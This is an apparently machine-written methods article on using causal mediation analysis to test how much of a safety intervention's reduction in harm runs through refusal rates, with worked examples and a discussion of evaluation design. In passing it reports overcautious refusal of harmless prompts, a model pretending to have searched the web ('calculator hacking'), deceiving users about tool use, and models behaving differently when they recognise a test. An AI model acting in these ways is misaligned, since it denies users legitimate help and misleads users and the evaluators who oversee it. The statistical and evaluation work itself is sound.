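# Natural direct and indirect effects with time-varying mediators: testing whether safety interventions work through the metrics they are scored on

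## Direct and indirect effects of a safety intervention

Causal mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for splitting a treatment's effect on an outcome into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. Epidemiologists and social scientists use it when they know that a drug or a programme works and want to know how. The same question comes up in AI safety. A developer trains a language model to be safer and then scores it on a behaviour that is easy to count, such as refusals. The refusal rate, the share of a specified set of requests that the model declines to answer, is a proxy for harm reduction, which is the purpose of the training. Mediation analysis can test how much of a fall in harm came about through the change in refusal rate.

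Comparing refusals and unsafe responses before and after training doesn't show whether the training reduced unsafe responses by increasing refusals. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, to refuse requests for political propaganda and targeted persuasion. In one configuration, refusals rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and the average share of unsafe responses on three broader benchmarks of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. They also measured refusals and unsafe responses on those benchmarks at each epoch (one pass through the training data) of every run. In the groups of runs where both rates changed appreciably, 22 runs in all, their correlation averaged about −0.99. The correlation was much weaker in the other eight runs, where the rates barely changed.

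A correlation of −0.99 does not show how much of the drop in harm came from refusals. Each epoch changes the whole model, including which requests it declines and what it writes when it answers. If later epochs make the answers vaguer as well as rarer, harm falls by both routes, and the refusal and harm curves can track each other as closely as if refusals accounted for the whole drop. Refusals probably did account for most of it in this case. The same configuration also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test for overcautious models, against 2% before training, and a model that refuses so readily has few chances to do harm, though this is a guess from the numbers.

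Harm can also fall without an increase in refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), from OpenAI, compared two versions of a model that were intended to differ only in their safety training. The first learned to refuse, while the second learned from a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so that it does best by giving whatever part of an answer is safe to give. On prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers judged 90% of the second version's responses safe, against 87% for the first, and it produced a third fewer clearly unsafe responses while relying less on flat refusals. Ranking the two versions by refusal rate would presumably have favoured the first, which was no safer and much less helpful.

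### Potential outcomes and the effects built from them

The terms for separating these routes come from the theory of potential outcomes, which are the values that variables would take under a stated setting, whether or not anyone observes that setting. For a single request, let A be the treatment, here the safety intervention under test, with A = 1 for the model that has had it and A = 0 for the stated alternative, normally the same model without it. Let M be the mediator, with M = 1 if the model refuses the request and M = 0 if it answers. Let Y be the harm that follows, on a scale from 0 to 1.

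M(a) is the decision the model would make under treatment a, and Y(a, m) is the harm that would result if we set the treatment to a and forced the decision to m. If we set the treatment to a but don't force the decision, the harm is Y(a, M(a)).

Harm needs to be measured separately from refusal, because an agent may try to help with a harmful request and produce nothing usable. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to scientific agents built on language models. They reported refusals separately from harmful compliance, noting that a response can be neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

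The total effect is the difference in average harm between the treated and the untreated version. With E for the average over requests,

TE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))].

An ordinary randomised comparison estimates the total effect of an intervention, which is what most people mean when they say it worked. To separate the direct effect from the indirect effect, the analyst also has to account for the mediator, M.

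The simplest thing to do is to pin it. The controlled direct effect is the effect of the treatment when the mediator has one fixed value for every unit:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)].

CDE(0), for instance, compares the harm of the two versions when both have to answer everything. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) illustrates the idea with a drug that gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which changes how well the drug works. The controlled direct effect is the drug's effect when every patient takes the same prescribed dose of aspirin.

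*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of this reasoning in scoring language models. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, one language model judges the answers of others and tends to favour long ones. Dubois and colleagues treated length as an unwanted mediator. To estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's, they fitted a regression with a term for length and then set that term to zero. Before the correction, one model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was prompted for brevity or detail. Afterwards it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on the Chatbot Arena site rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction was meant to remove the effect of length from the score, whereas a test of the refusal rate has to measure how much of an intervention's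 effect passes through that rate.

Controlled effects cannot measure an indirect effect, as Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Challenges in Statistics*. Holding the treatment fixed and switching the mediator by hand from answering to refusing gives the effect of refusing on harm, which may be large even if the training never changed a refusal. An indirect effect has to include the step from treatment to mediator. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of gender bias in models that handle images and text, illustrates the difference. It measures bias by forcibly replacing internal activations, but the natural indirect effect, which involves no forcing, was near zero, so the models could represent gender information without using it.

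Older methods, going back to Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s, assumed linear relationships, in which the direct effect is the same at every value of the mediator. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, dropped that assumption, and Pearl later gave the resulting effects their general form and called them "natural". These effects are defined using a nested potential outcome, Y(a, M(a′)), which is the harm under treatment a when the mediator takes the value it would have had under treatment a′.

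That expression is easier to picture with models than with patients. Imagine a hybrid system in which the untreated version decides whether to refuse each request, and the treated version writes whatever reply that decision calls for. The harm from this system is Y(1, M(0)). The natural direct effect is the change in harm from applying the treatment while each unit's mediator keeps its untreated value,

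NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))],

and the natural indirect effect is the change from then moving only the mediator, from its untreated to its treated value:

NIE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))].

The natural direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect because the middle term cancels. Unlike the controlled direct effect, the natural direct effect leaves each request with the decision it would have received without the intervention. Pearl wanted such a quantity because a manufacturer who plans to remove the drug's headache side effect needs to know whether the drug will still work among patients who take aspirin for their usual reasons. Fixing one aspirin dose for everyone wouldn't tell the manufacturer this. Similarly, a developer may want to know whether the same training would still reduce harm if it didn't change which requests are refused.

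However, nobody observes Y(1, M(0)) for requests that one version answers and the other refuses. If the treated version is the one that refuses, there is no treated answer to score for harm. Comparing treated with untreated harm among the requests that each version answered adjusts for the intermediate variable, which Robins and Greenland showed can give a biased direct effect. For example, the treated version may answer only the mildest requests. Robins and Greenland also showed that randomising only the treatment cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where every patient gets both treatments one after the other.

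### One measurement, worked through

Suppose the untreated version refuses 60% of a set of harmful requests and the treated version refuses 90%. After a refusal, average harm is 0.05 under either version, because some refusals leak useful information. After an answer, it is 0.50 untreated and 0.40 treated, so the training has also made the answers slightly less harmful. Suppose also that the requests are similar enough for these averages to hold regardless of which ones a version answers. Real requests rarely are, but the assumption simplifies the arithmetic.

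Average harm without the treatment is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.230. With the treatment it is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.085. The total effect is the difference, −0.145.

The hybrid system, with untreated refusals and treated answers, has an average harm of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.190. The opposite hybrid, Y(0, M(1)), refuses exactly what the treated version would refuse, but the untreated version writes the answers. Its average harm is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.095.

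| Average harm | Refusals as without treatment (60%) | Refusals as with treatment (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replies as without treatment | 0.230 | 0.095 |
| Replies as with treatment | 0.190 | 0.085 |

The treatment moves the model from the top left cell to the bottom right, and its effect can be split in two ways, depending on the order of the steps. Moving down and then across gives a direct effect of −4.0 points and an indirect effect of −10.5, so refusals account for 72% of the fall in harm. Moving across and then down gives an indirect effect of −13.5 points and a direct effect of −1.0, so refusals account for 93%.

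Both answers are correct and use the same four numbers. To see why they differ by three points, suppose there are 100 requests and the treated version refuses everything the untreated version refused. Both versions refuse sixty of the requests, so the harm from those doesn't change. Both answer ten, and the treated version's milder answers lower average harm over all 100 requests by 1.0 point, which is a direct effect in either order. The untreated version answers the other thirty, and the treated version refuses them. Average harm on those thirty drops from 0.50 to 0.05, which lowers the overall average by 13.5 points. But even if the treated version had answered them, its milder answers would have lowered their average harm from 0.50 to 0.40, and the overall average by 3.0 points. Those 3.0 points count as direct in the first order and as indirect in the second.

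Statisticians call this an interaction between treatment and mediator, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Refusing a request prevents 45 points of harm when the alternative is an untreated answer and 35 points when it is a treated one. Multiplying each by the 30-point rise in refusals gives the two indirect effects, reductions in harm of 13.5 and 10.5 points. The interaction also makes the controlled direct effects differ. CDE(1) is zero because refusals are equally harmless under both versions, while CDE(0) is −10 points.

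*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) pairs a "pure" direct effect with a "total" indirect effect in the first order, and a total direct effect with a pure indirect effect in the second. The two pairs generally differ when treatment and mediator interact on the additive scale. It helps to check which convention a study follows, because Pearl's original definitions measure both effects from the untreated starting point. In the example, those effects are −4.0 and −13.5, which add up to −17.5, a reduction 3 points larger than the actual one. Pearl's theorem for the general case is that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from treated to untreated. That direct effect is 1.0 point of added harm, so the total effect is −13.5 − 1.0 = −14.5.

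When a treatment and its mediator work only in combination, the direct and indirect effects can both be zero even though the treatment works. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an illustration from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks the disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein does anything alone, so the direct and indirect effects measured from the untreated state are both zero, yet patients get better. Depending on the order of decomposition, the protein accounts for either 100% of the cure or none of it, and a single percentage is worthless when the gap is that large. The gap between 72% and 93% is tolerable, and the sensible course is to report both figures.

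### What the split means for a score based on refusals

A large indirect effect, as in the example, means that most of the treatment's effect on harm went through the refusal rate. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), which applies the same decomposition to activations inside a generative model, interprets a small direct effect similarly, as a sign that the mediator captures most of the effect and is a promising place to intervene. This result is reassuring about the intervention just tested, but it is weaker evidence about the developer's next one, which may raise refusals by some other means. Validating a surrogate measure takes more than one such result. The indirect share also doesn't account for lost usefulness, so it could be close to 100% even for a model that is useless because it refuses 74% of harmless prompts.

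A large direct effect in the helpful direction means that the refusal rate understates the intervention's benefit. Most of the benefit came through something else, which the analysis can't identify because "direct" only means "not through this mediator". The answers may have become less detailed, or the model may have steered users towards something safer. Yuan and colleagues' comparison of two models gives an idea of how large such changes can be. Among the unsafe responses to prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking carried moderate or high potential for harm, against 42.7% of those from the older o3. The models differ in much besides safety training, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of that training, but it does show a difference in the severity of failures that a count of refusals would miss.

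The direct and indirect effects are harder to interpret when they have opposite signs. Pearl cites an old example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also encourages thrombosis, so the pill could raise the risk directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancies. Something similar can happen with refusals. Suppose training instead raises the refusal rate from 60% to 70%, but the average harm of an answer rises from 0.50 to 0.65, perhaps because the model has also become more capable. Average harm after training is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.230, the same as before. If refusals had stayed as they were without training, it would be 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.290. The direct effect is therefore +6.0 points, the indirect effect is −6.0, and the total is zero. A developer who scores this intervention on refusals sees a ten-point improvement. The extra refusals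 do prevent harm, but only enough to offset the harm that the same training added to the answers.

The reverse pattern is equally possible, and safe-completion-style training could plausibly produce it. Suppose refusals fall from 60% to 40% while the harm of an answer falls from 0.50 to 0.20. Average harm drops from 0.230 to 0.140, even though the intervention would appear to reduce safety if judged by the refusal rate alone. In the first order of decomposition, the direct effect is −12.0 points and the indirect effect is +3.0.

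Percentages stop making sense in such cases. In the last example, the share running through refusals is −33% and the direct share is 133%. In the example before it, the shares are undefined because the total effect is zero. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* warns that ratios above 100% or below zero are a product of the arithmetic, not evidence that one route is compensating for the other. It is better to report the effects themselves, in points of harm and with their signs.

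## Choosing the unit, the time scale and the measures

The simplest case is a single measurement of refusals for one pair of models. Developers usually measure refusals repeatedly, at every turn of a conversation, at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) of a training run or in every month of a deployment. Each time scale requires a different experiment, so an analyst has to pick a time scale before estimating anything. The most important choice is the unit, meaning whatever gets the treatment or goes without it. An experiment with few units can establish little about the treatment, however many measurements it takes on each.

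### Three time scales

| | Turns in a conversation | Checkpoints in a training run | Months or releases in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One conversation, or one user | One run: a complete training from a given starting point and random seed | A user account or a region; a whole release if nothing smaller is possible |
| Treatment | The treated model handles the conversation instead of the untreated one | The safety recipe replaces the alternative recipe | The account switches to the treated version instead of keeping the old one |
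| Repeated mediator | Refusal or answer at each turn | Refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts at each checkpoint | Monthly refusal rate on real traffic |
| Likely confounders | The user's intent and persistence; how the user rewords a request after a refusal | General capability and the vagueness of answers, which change along with refusals | System-prompt updates, news events, changes in who uses the product and for what |
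| Outcome | Harm from what the user has obtained by the end | Harm from the final model's answers | Confirmed misuse, complaints, incidents |
| What an experimenter can randomise | The model; in a simulation, also the decision at each turn | The recipe and the seed, but not the refusal rate alone | Which accounts switch, and when |

On the scale of turns, the main difficulty is that users react. Someone who meets a refusal may reword the request, split it into innocent-looking parts or give up. What they write next is a treatment-induced confounder because it depends on the earlier refusal, and therefore on the treatment, and affects both the model's next decision (a later mediator) and the eventual harm (the outcome). Experiments are easy to run on this scale because software can assign a model to each conversation at random. But users carry what they learn from one conversation to the next,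 so it is safer to keep each person on one version of the model and use the person as the unit.

Checkpoints from one training run are repeated measurements of a single unit, though they are easy to miscount as separate units. López-Ávila and colleagues, for example, saved a checkpoint at each of up to 12 epochs, which gives up to 12 measurements of each run. An experimenter can assign recipes and seeds to runs at random, but can't easily set the refusal rate at epoch 4 without changing the rest of the model, because the same weights produce the refusals and the answers.

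In deployment, the prompts are no longer fixed. If people who keep being refused take their requests elsewhere, the monthly refusal rate falls even though the model hasn't changed. Companies also adjust their products between releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic. The median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from that model to its successor. Some of the variation within a deployment may come from updates to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. This is one reason why a before-and-after comparison of two releases is weak evidence. A staggered rollout, with the accounts that switch first chosen at random, gives much better evidence.

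The right unit and time scale depend on the claim. A developer choosing between two finished models needs to compare conversations. Someone recommending a training method to other developers needs to compare training runs, and a regulator studying fraud needs to follow accounts or regions for months.

### Why thousands of prompts do not replace several runs

A developer who trains one model with a new safety recipe and one without it, then tests each on 10,000 prompts, will learn a great deal about those two models. But for a claim about the recipe, the experiment has only one unit on each side, because a second run of the same recipe with a different random seed, which sets things such as the order of the training examples, would produce a different model.

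Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much harmfulness scores vary between fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on each of two harmless instruction datasets, repeating every combination with five seeds and saving a checkpoint at each of five epochs. Their harmfulness score was the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model after four epochs on the Dolly dataset, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Part of that spread came from randomness in generating the answers, but the scores still varied between seeds when they switched that randomness off.

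A little arithmetic shows why more prompts can't remove this variation. For R runs with n responses each, the variance of the average score is

σ²(run)/R + σ²(response)/(R × n),

where σ(run) is the standard deviation between runs and σ(response) is the standard deviation between responses within a run. Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. Take 4 points for σ(run), which is roughly what a nine-point spread over five runs implies, and an average harmfulness of 0.78. One run with 10,000 responses then has a standard error of 4.0 points. Five runs with 440 fresh prompts each, 2,200 responses in all, have a standard error of 2.0. Four points may be pessimistic, since it comes from the worst case that Fraser and colleagues found.

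Other estimates of the variation between runs are smaller or harder to compare, but none is negligible. López-Ávila and colleagues repeated three of their recipes with a second seed. At matching epochs, the two seeds differed by up to 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe responses and up to 8.0 points in refusals of harmless prompts. The fall in unsafe responses in their strongest configuration is far larger than that, but a two-point difference between recipes could come from the seed alone. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) traced 49% of the variance in average non-refusal across 150 small models to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. Outside safety, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error usually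 reported.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers often resample answers from a trained model instead. *SHARD* (2026), which tests a method for keeping models both safe and helpful, held the trained model fixed and generated five answers to each of 50 prompts, because retraining every model with several seeds exceeded the compute budget. The paper acknowledges that resampling doesn't substitute for retraining. Resampling estimates how much one model's answers vary, but not how much models trained with the same recipe differ from each other.

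Getting the unit wrong makes results look more certain than they are. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared models' refusals on biology prompts and found that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. Grouping the 12,684 responses by prompt gave a 95% interval of 14.6 to 30.3. Grouping them by model, with only 18 models, gave an interval of 5.7 to 77.6. The wider interval is the right one because the provider varies between models, not between prompts. Similarly, an analyst comparing training recipes should group responses by training run, and even five runs per recipe are few for a reliable interval.

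If the claim concerns one finished model, prompts are the right unit, but repeated answers to one prompt don't count as extra units. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from the Claude 2 model card. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. That supports an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw such a response in five tries. It doesn't give the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would see.

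### What a refusal score measures

Refusals are harder to count than they look, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five seeds. An AI judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. At temperature zero, where responses should barely vary, the label still changed on 5% to 12% of prompts, partly because the judge was inconsistent. Two judges agreed on 89% of responses.

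Whether this instability is measurement error depends on the mediator. If the mediator is the decision made in a particular conversation, the analyst can observe it, and only the judge's mistakes are errors. If it is the model's tendency to refuse a certain request, one try is a noisy measurement, and noise in a mediator usually makes the indirect effect look smaller than it is. Larsen recommends one try per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

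A refusal rate also doesn't show which requests a model refuses. To examine this, Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same protein-design task, but the target is a harmless human protein in the first, a protein from a dangerous pathogen in the second, and a toxin or a protein from an even more tightly controlled organism in the third. In May 2026, refusal rates on these prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models.

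The models that refused most were not the best at telling the targets apart. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of the riskiest prompts but also 91.5% of the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh in overall refusals but had the widest gap of any model, refusing 81.7% of the riskiest prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both refused all of the riskiest prompts, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. A developer tracking refusals between those two releases would have seen a large rise that could not prevent any harm from the riskiest prompts. The benchmark is also limited because its riskiest prompts still describe legitimate research, so refusing them isn't clearly the right decision.

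Weidener and colleagues also used a five-level scale instead of a yes-or-no label: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-response. Partial compliance made up 15.8% of responses. Counting it and the non-responses as refusals would raise the overall refusal rate from 30.2% to 47.3%. This would hardly change the ranking of models, but mediation analysis depends on the size of the change in refusals. The paper also defines refusals inconsistently, as direct refusals and non-responses in the methods but as direct and indirect refusals in the results.

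It also helps to record where each refusal came from. On a separate set of 15 plainly harmful prompts, every refusal from Anthropic's models came from a content filter outside the model. If the treatment is a change in the model's training, a filter's refusals may not reflect the behavior of either version of the model, and counting them would make the mediator a less accurate measure of the model's own refusals.

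Even with perfect labels, a refusal rate may combine several distinct behaviours. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using 81 models' results on HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests. The results came from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. If models differ only in one general tendency to refuse, one ability score per model should be enough to predict which requests it handles safely.

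On results held back from the fitting, several scores per model predicted better than one. The best version with a single score had a prediction error of 0.322 (log-loss, where lower is better). Using three scores, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, cut the error to 0.258. Seven scores, one for each subject area, gave 0.255, so the data don't settle how many tendencies there are. Copyright was the most distinct, probably because reproducing a text depends on having memorised it. Larsen's copyright prompts were also unusual in that 89% of them had unstable labels. Copyright doesn't fully explain the improvement, though, because without the copyright items two scores still predicted better than one, with an error of 0.278 against 0.293.

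The audit covers a convenience sample of models, and AI judges scored the responses. A response passed only if both judges gave it a perfect safety score, which is close to a refusal but not identical. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a ten-point rise in refusals as one well-defined change. A ten-point rise in copyright refusals would affect harm differently from the same rise in refusals on chemical weapons. The mediator is better defined as the refusal rate for one kind of request, or as several refusal rates together.

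Stewart and colleagues could not run the same test on three other refusal datasets because the models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average. Scores that high are also a problem for mediation analysis, because a treatment can't raise the refusal rate much if the untreated model already refuses nearly everything in the test. The estimated indirect effect will then be small even if refusals increase on harder requests.

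### Measuring harm without counting refusals

The simplest harm score is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, which is one minus the refusal rate. With harm defined as Y = 1 − M, the outcome Y(a, m) is 1 − m under either treatment. The natural direct effect is therefore

NDE = E[(1 − M(0)) − (1 − M(0))] = 0,

and the indirect effect equals the total effect, whatever the training did. In the worked example where refusals rose from 60% to 90%, this score would fall from 0.40 to 0.10, entirely through refusals. The milder answers of the treated model would disappear from the analysis. Refusals may well prevent harm, but a score built this way would attribute everything to them even if they didn't.

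In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran 13 open models on the prompts from five benchmarks, then scored each set of responses with all five benchmarks' scorers. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which treats almost any answer as unsafe, marked 97% of responses to that benchmark's own prompts as unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, marked about 12% of the same responses as unsafe. Overall, changing the scorer changed the models' unsafe rates more than changing the prompts did, although the difference was clear for only 8 of the 13 models.

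Composite scores are harder to judge. StrongREJECT's score combines whether the model refused with how specific and convincing its response was. Suppose a composite gives every refusal a score of zero and leaves the answers in the worked example at 0.50 and 0.40. Refusals would then account for 75% or 94% of the fall in harm, depending on the order of decomposition, compared with 72% or 93% when each refusal had a harm of 0.05. The distortion is small because those refusals did little harm. It would be larger if the model apologized and then gave useful details anyway, and the scorer counted that as a refusal.

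Using separate judges for refusal and harm is a reasonable precaution. López-Ávila and colleagues used WildGuard to label refusals and LlamaGuard-3 to label unsafe content in the same responses. The second judge will label almost every plain refusal safe, but it can also distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. For hate-speech requests, Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of the answers alone. Fine-tuning on Dolly made the Mistral model's answers more toxic on average. The Llama model fulfilled more unsafe requests as training went on, but the toxicity of its answers changed much less.

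Few safety benchmarks grade severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% rely mainly or only on binary rates. 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. An average effect treats a fall in severity from 5 to 4 as equal to a fall from 2 to 1, but without such a reason we can't tell whether the two prevent the same amount of harm.

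Test prompts also need weights that reflect how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests answered by the frequency of such requests in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% about sexual content. With frequencies from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, their formula gives roughly one answered self-harm request per 90,000 queries and one answered sexual content request per 110. (The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula.) The result of this formula depends on the refusal rate, so it can't be the outcome in a test of refusals, but the frequencies can still be used to weight a graded harm score.

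#### Simulated deployment

Real conversations avoid much of this reweighting. In the method that Williams and colleagues at OpenAI described in July 2026, researchers cut off de-identified conversations with an earlier model after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. AI graders check the replies for misbehaviour, including disallowed content and deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same graders check real traffic, so the researchers can compare their forecasts with what happened. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models.

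The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For the disallowed-content categories, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. The predicted frequencies were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

The simulation did less well for GPT-5.4. It was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, and no better on average. Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which they may be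 able to fix.

This method suits a one-turn mediation test because two versions of a model can continue the same conversation, and the analyst gets a refusal decision and a graded reply from each. It's less useful for studying repeated refusals, because the earlier turns come from the old model and the simulation stops after one reply, before the user can react.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for models to recognise a test. An AI detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated deployments. If a model refuses more readily when it recognises a test, a conventional evaluation will mismeasure both how often it refuses and how much harm it does.

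#### Field outcomes

The graders in a simulation assess what a model writes, not later outcomes such as money lost to fraud. Data on such outcomes are scarce. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), scams, blackmail and other criminal uses of AI-generated content are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

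Even with better records, investigators could rarely trace a fraud to one conversation, and reports might arrive months later. Someone refused by one model may also get the same help from another. A score based on the first model's text counts that refusal as a success even though it prevented nothing, so the score can overstate the indirect effect. For most developers, the best available main outcome is probably a graded score on realistic conversations, with confirmed incidents used to check whether the grades track real harm.

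### How many prompts a rare harm needs

Severe harms are rare, and a test needs a large sample to detect a change in a rare event. Kaur considers an intervention that halves the rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting that fall with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives

n = (1.6449 + 0.8416)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 3,679

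prompts for each version of the model. The first two numbers correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. By Kaur's calculation, a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the popular AdvBench set, would detect the same improvement only 23% of the time.

The number of prompts needed grows quickly as harm becomes rarer. Detecting a drop in the rate of harmful responses from 0.1% to 0.05% would take about 37,000 prompts per version. At a rate of 0.1%, a test of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of producing no harmful responses, so finding none is weak evidence of safety.

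These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain families of prompts built from the same template. Prompts in the same family tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur applies a standard correction, multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, which raises the sample size from 3,679 prompts to about 7,000.

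Separating direct from indirect effects can require still more prompts. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected. If half of the reduction is a direct effect, detecting that half takes about four times as many prompts as detecting the whole, assuming both estimates are equally noisy. Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because differences between prompts then partly cancel out.

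No realistic sample of ordinary conversations is large enough to study the rarest harms. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. They suggest oversampling conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for this with weights. Another option is to count borderline answers as harmful, which raises the measured rate and reduces the sample needed. But the analysis then explains a fall in borderline answers, and severe cases may not fall with them.

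## Why repeated measurement defeats natural effects, and what to estimate instead

An effect is unidentified when two different values of it would produce exactly the same data. A larger sample reduces random error but can't fix this. With one measurement of refusals, an analyst can identify the natural direct and indirect effects under four assumptions, one of which nobody can test. With two or more measurements, the analyst usually can't identify these effects even under those assumptions and has to estimate something else.

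### What one measurement requires

C stands for baseline variables, which the treatment can't affect, such as the topic of the opening request. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of".

| Assumption | In symbols | Does randomising the treatment secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside C affects both the treatment and harm | Y(a, m) ⊥ A, given C | Yes |
| Nothing outside C affects both the treatment and the mediator | M(a) ⊥ A, given C | Yes |
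| Within each treatment group, nothing outside C affects both the mediator and harm | Y(a, m) ⊥ M, given A = a and C | No |
| Cross-world independence: harm under one treatment is independent of the mediator value under the other | Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a′), given C | No |

The analyst also needs consistency (a forced refusal has the same result as one that occurs on its own) and positivity (every mediator value under comparison can occur in every relevant group). Positivity fails if the treated version refuses every request of a certain kind, because it then gives no answers to those requests for the analyst to score.

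Every assumption in the table except cross-world independence concerns one setting of the treatment at a time. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, points out that randomising the mediator as well as the treatment would remove any confounding between mediator and harm. But it would also hide the treatment's effect on the mediator, without which there is no indirect effect. No such experiment can test cross-world independence, because it relates Y(1, m) to M(0), and no unit can be both treated and untreated at the same time.

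Under these assumptions, Pearl's mediation formula gives the average harm when the treatment is a and the mediator takes the value it would have had under a′:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ_c Σ_m E[Y | a, m, c] P(m | a′, c) P(c).

The formula takes the average harm under treatment a at each mediator value and weights it by how often that value occurs under a′. This calculation, with no baseline variables, gave 0.190 for the hybrid system in the one-turn example.

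Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, set out a short proof that shows where each assumption enters. Within a level of C,

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ_m E[Y(a, m) | M(a′) = m] P(M(a′) = m)

= Σ_m E[Y(a, m)] P(M(a′) = m)

= Σ_m E[Y | a, m] P(m | a′).

The first line only groups units by their mediator value under a′. The second line drops the condition M(a′) = m, which requires cross-world independence. The last line replaces potential outcomes with observed averages, using consistency and the other three assumptions.

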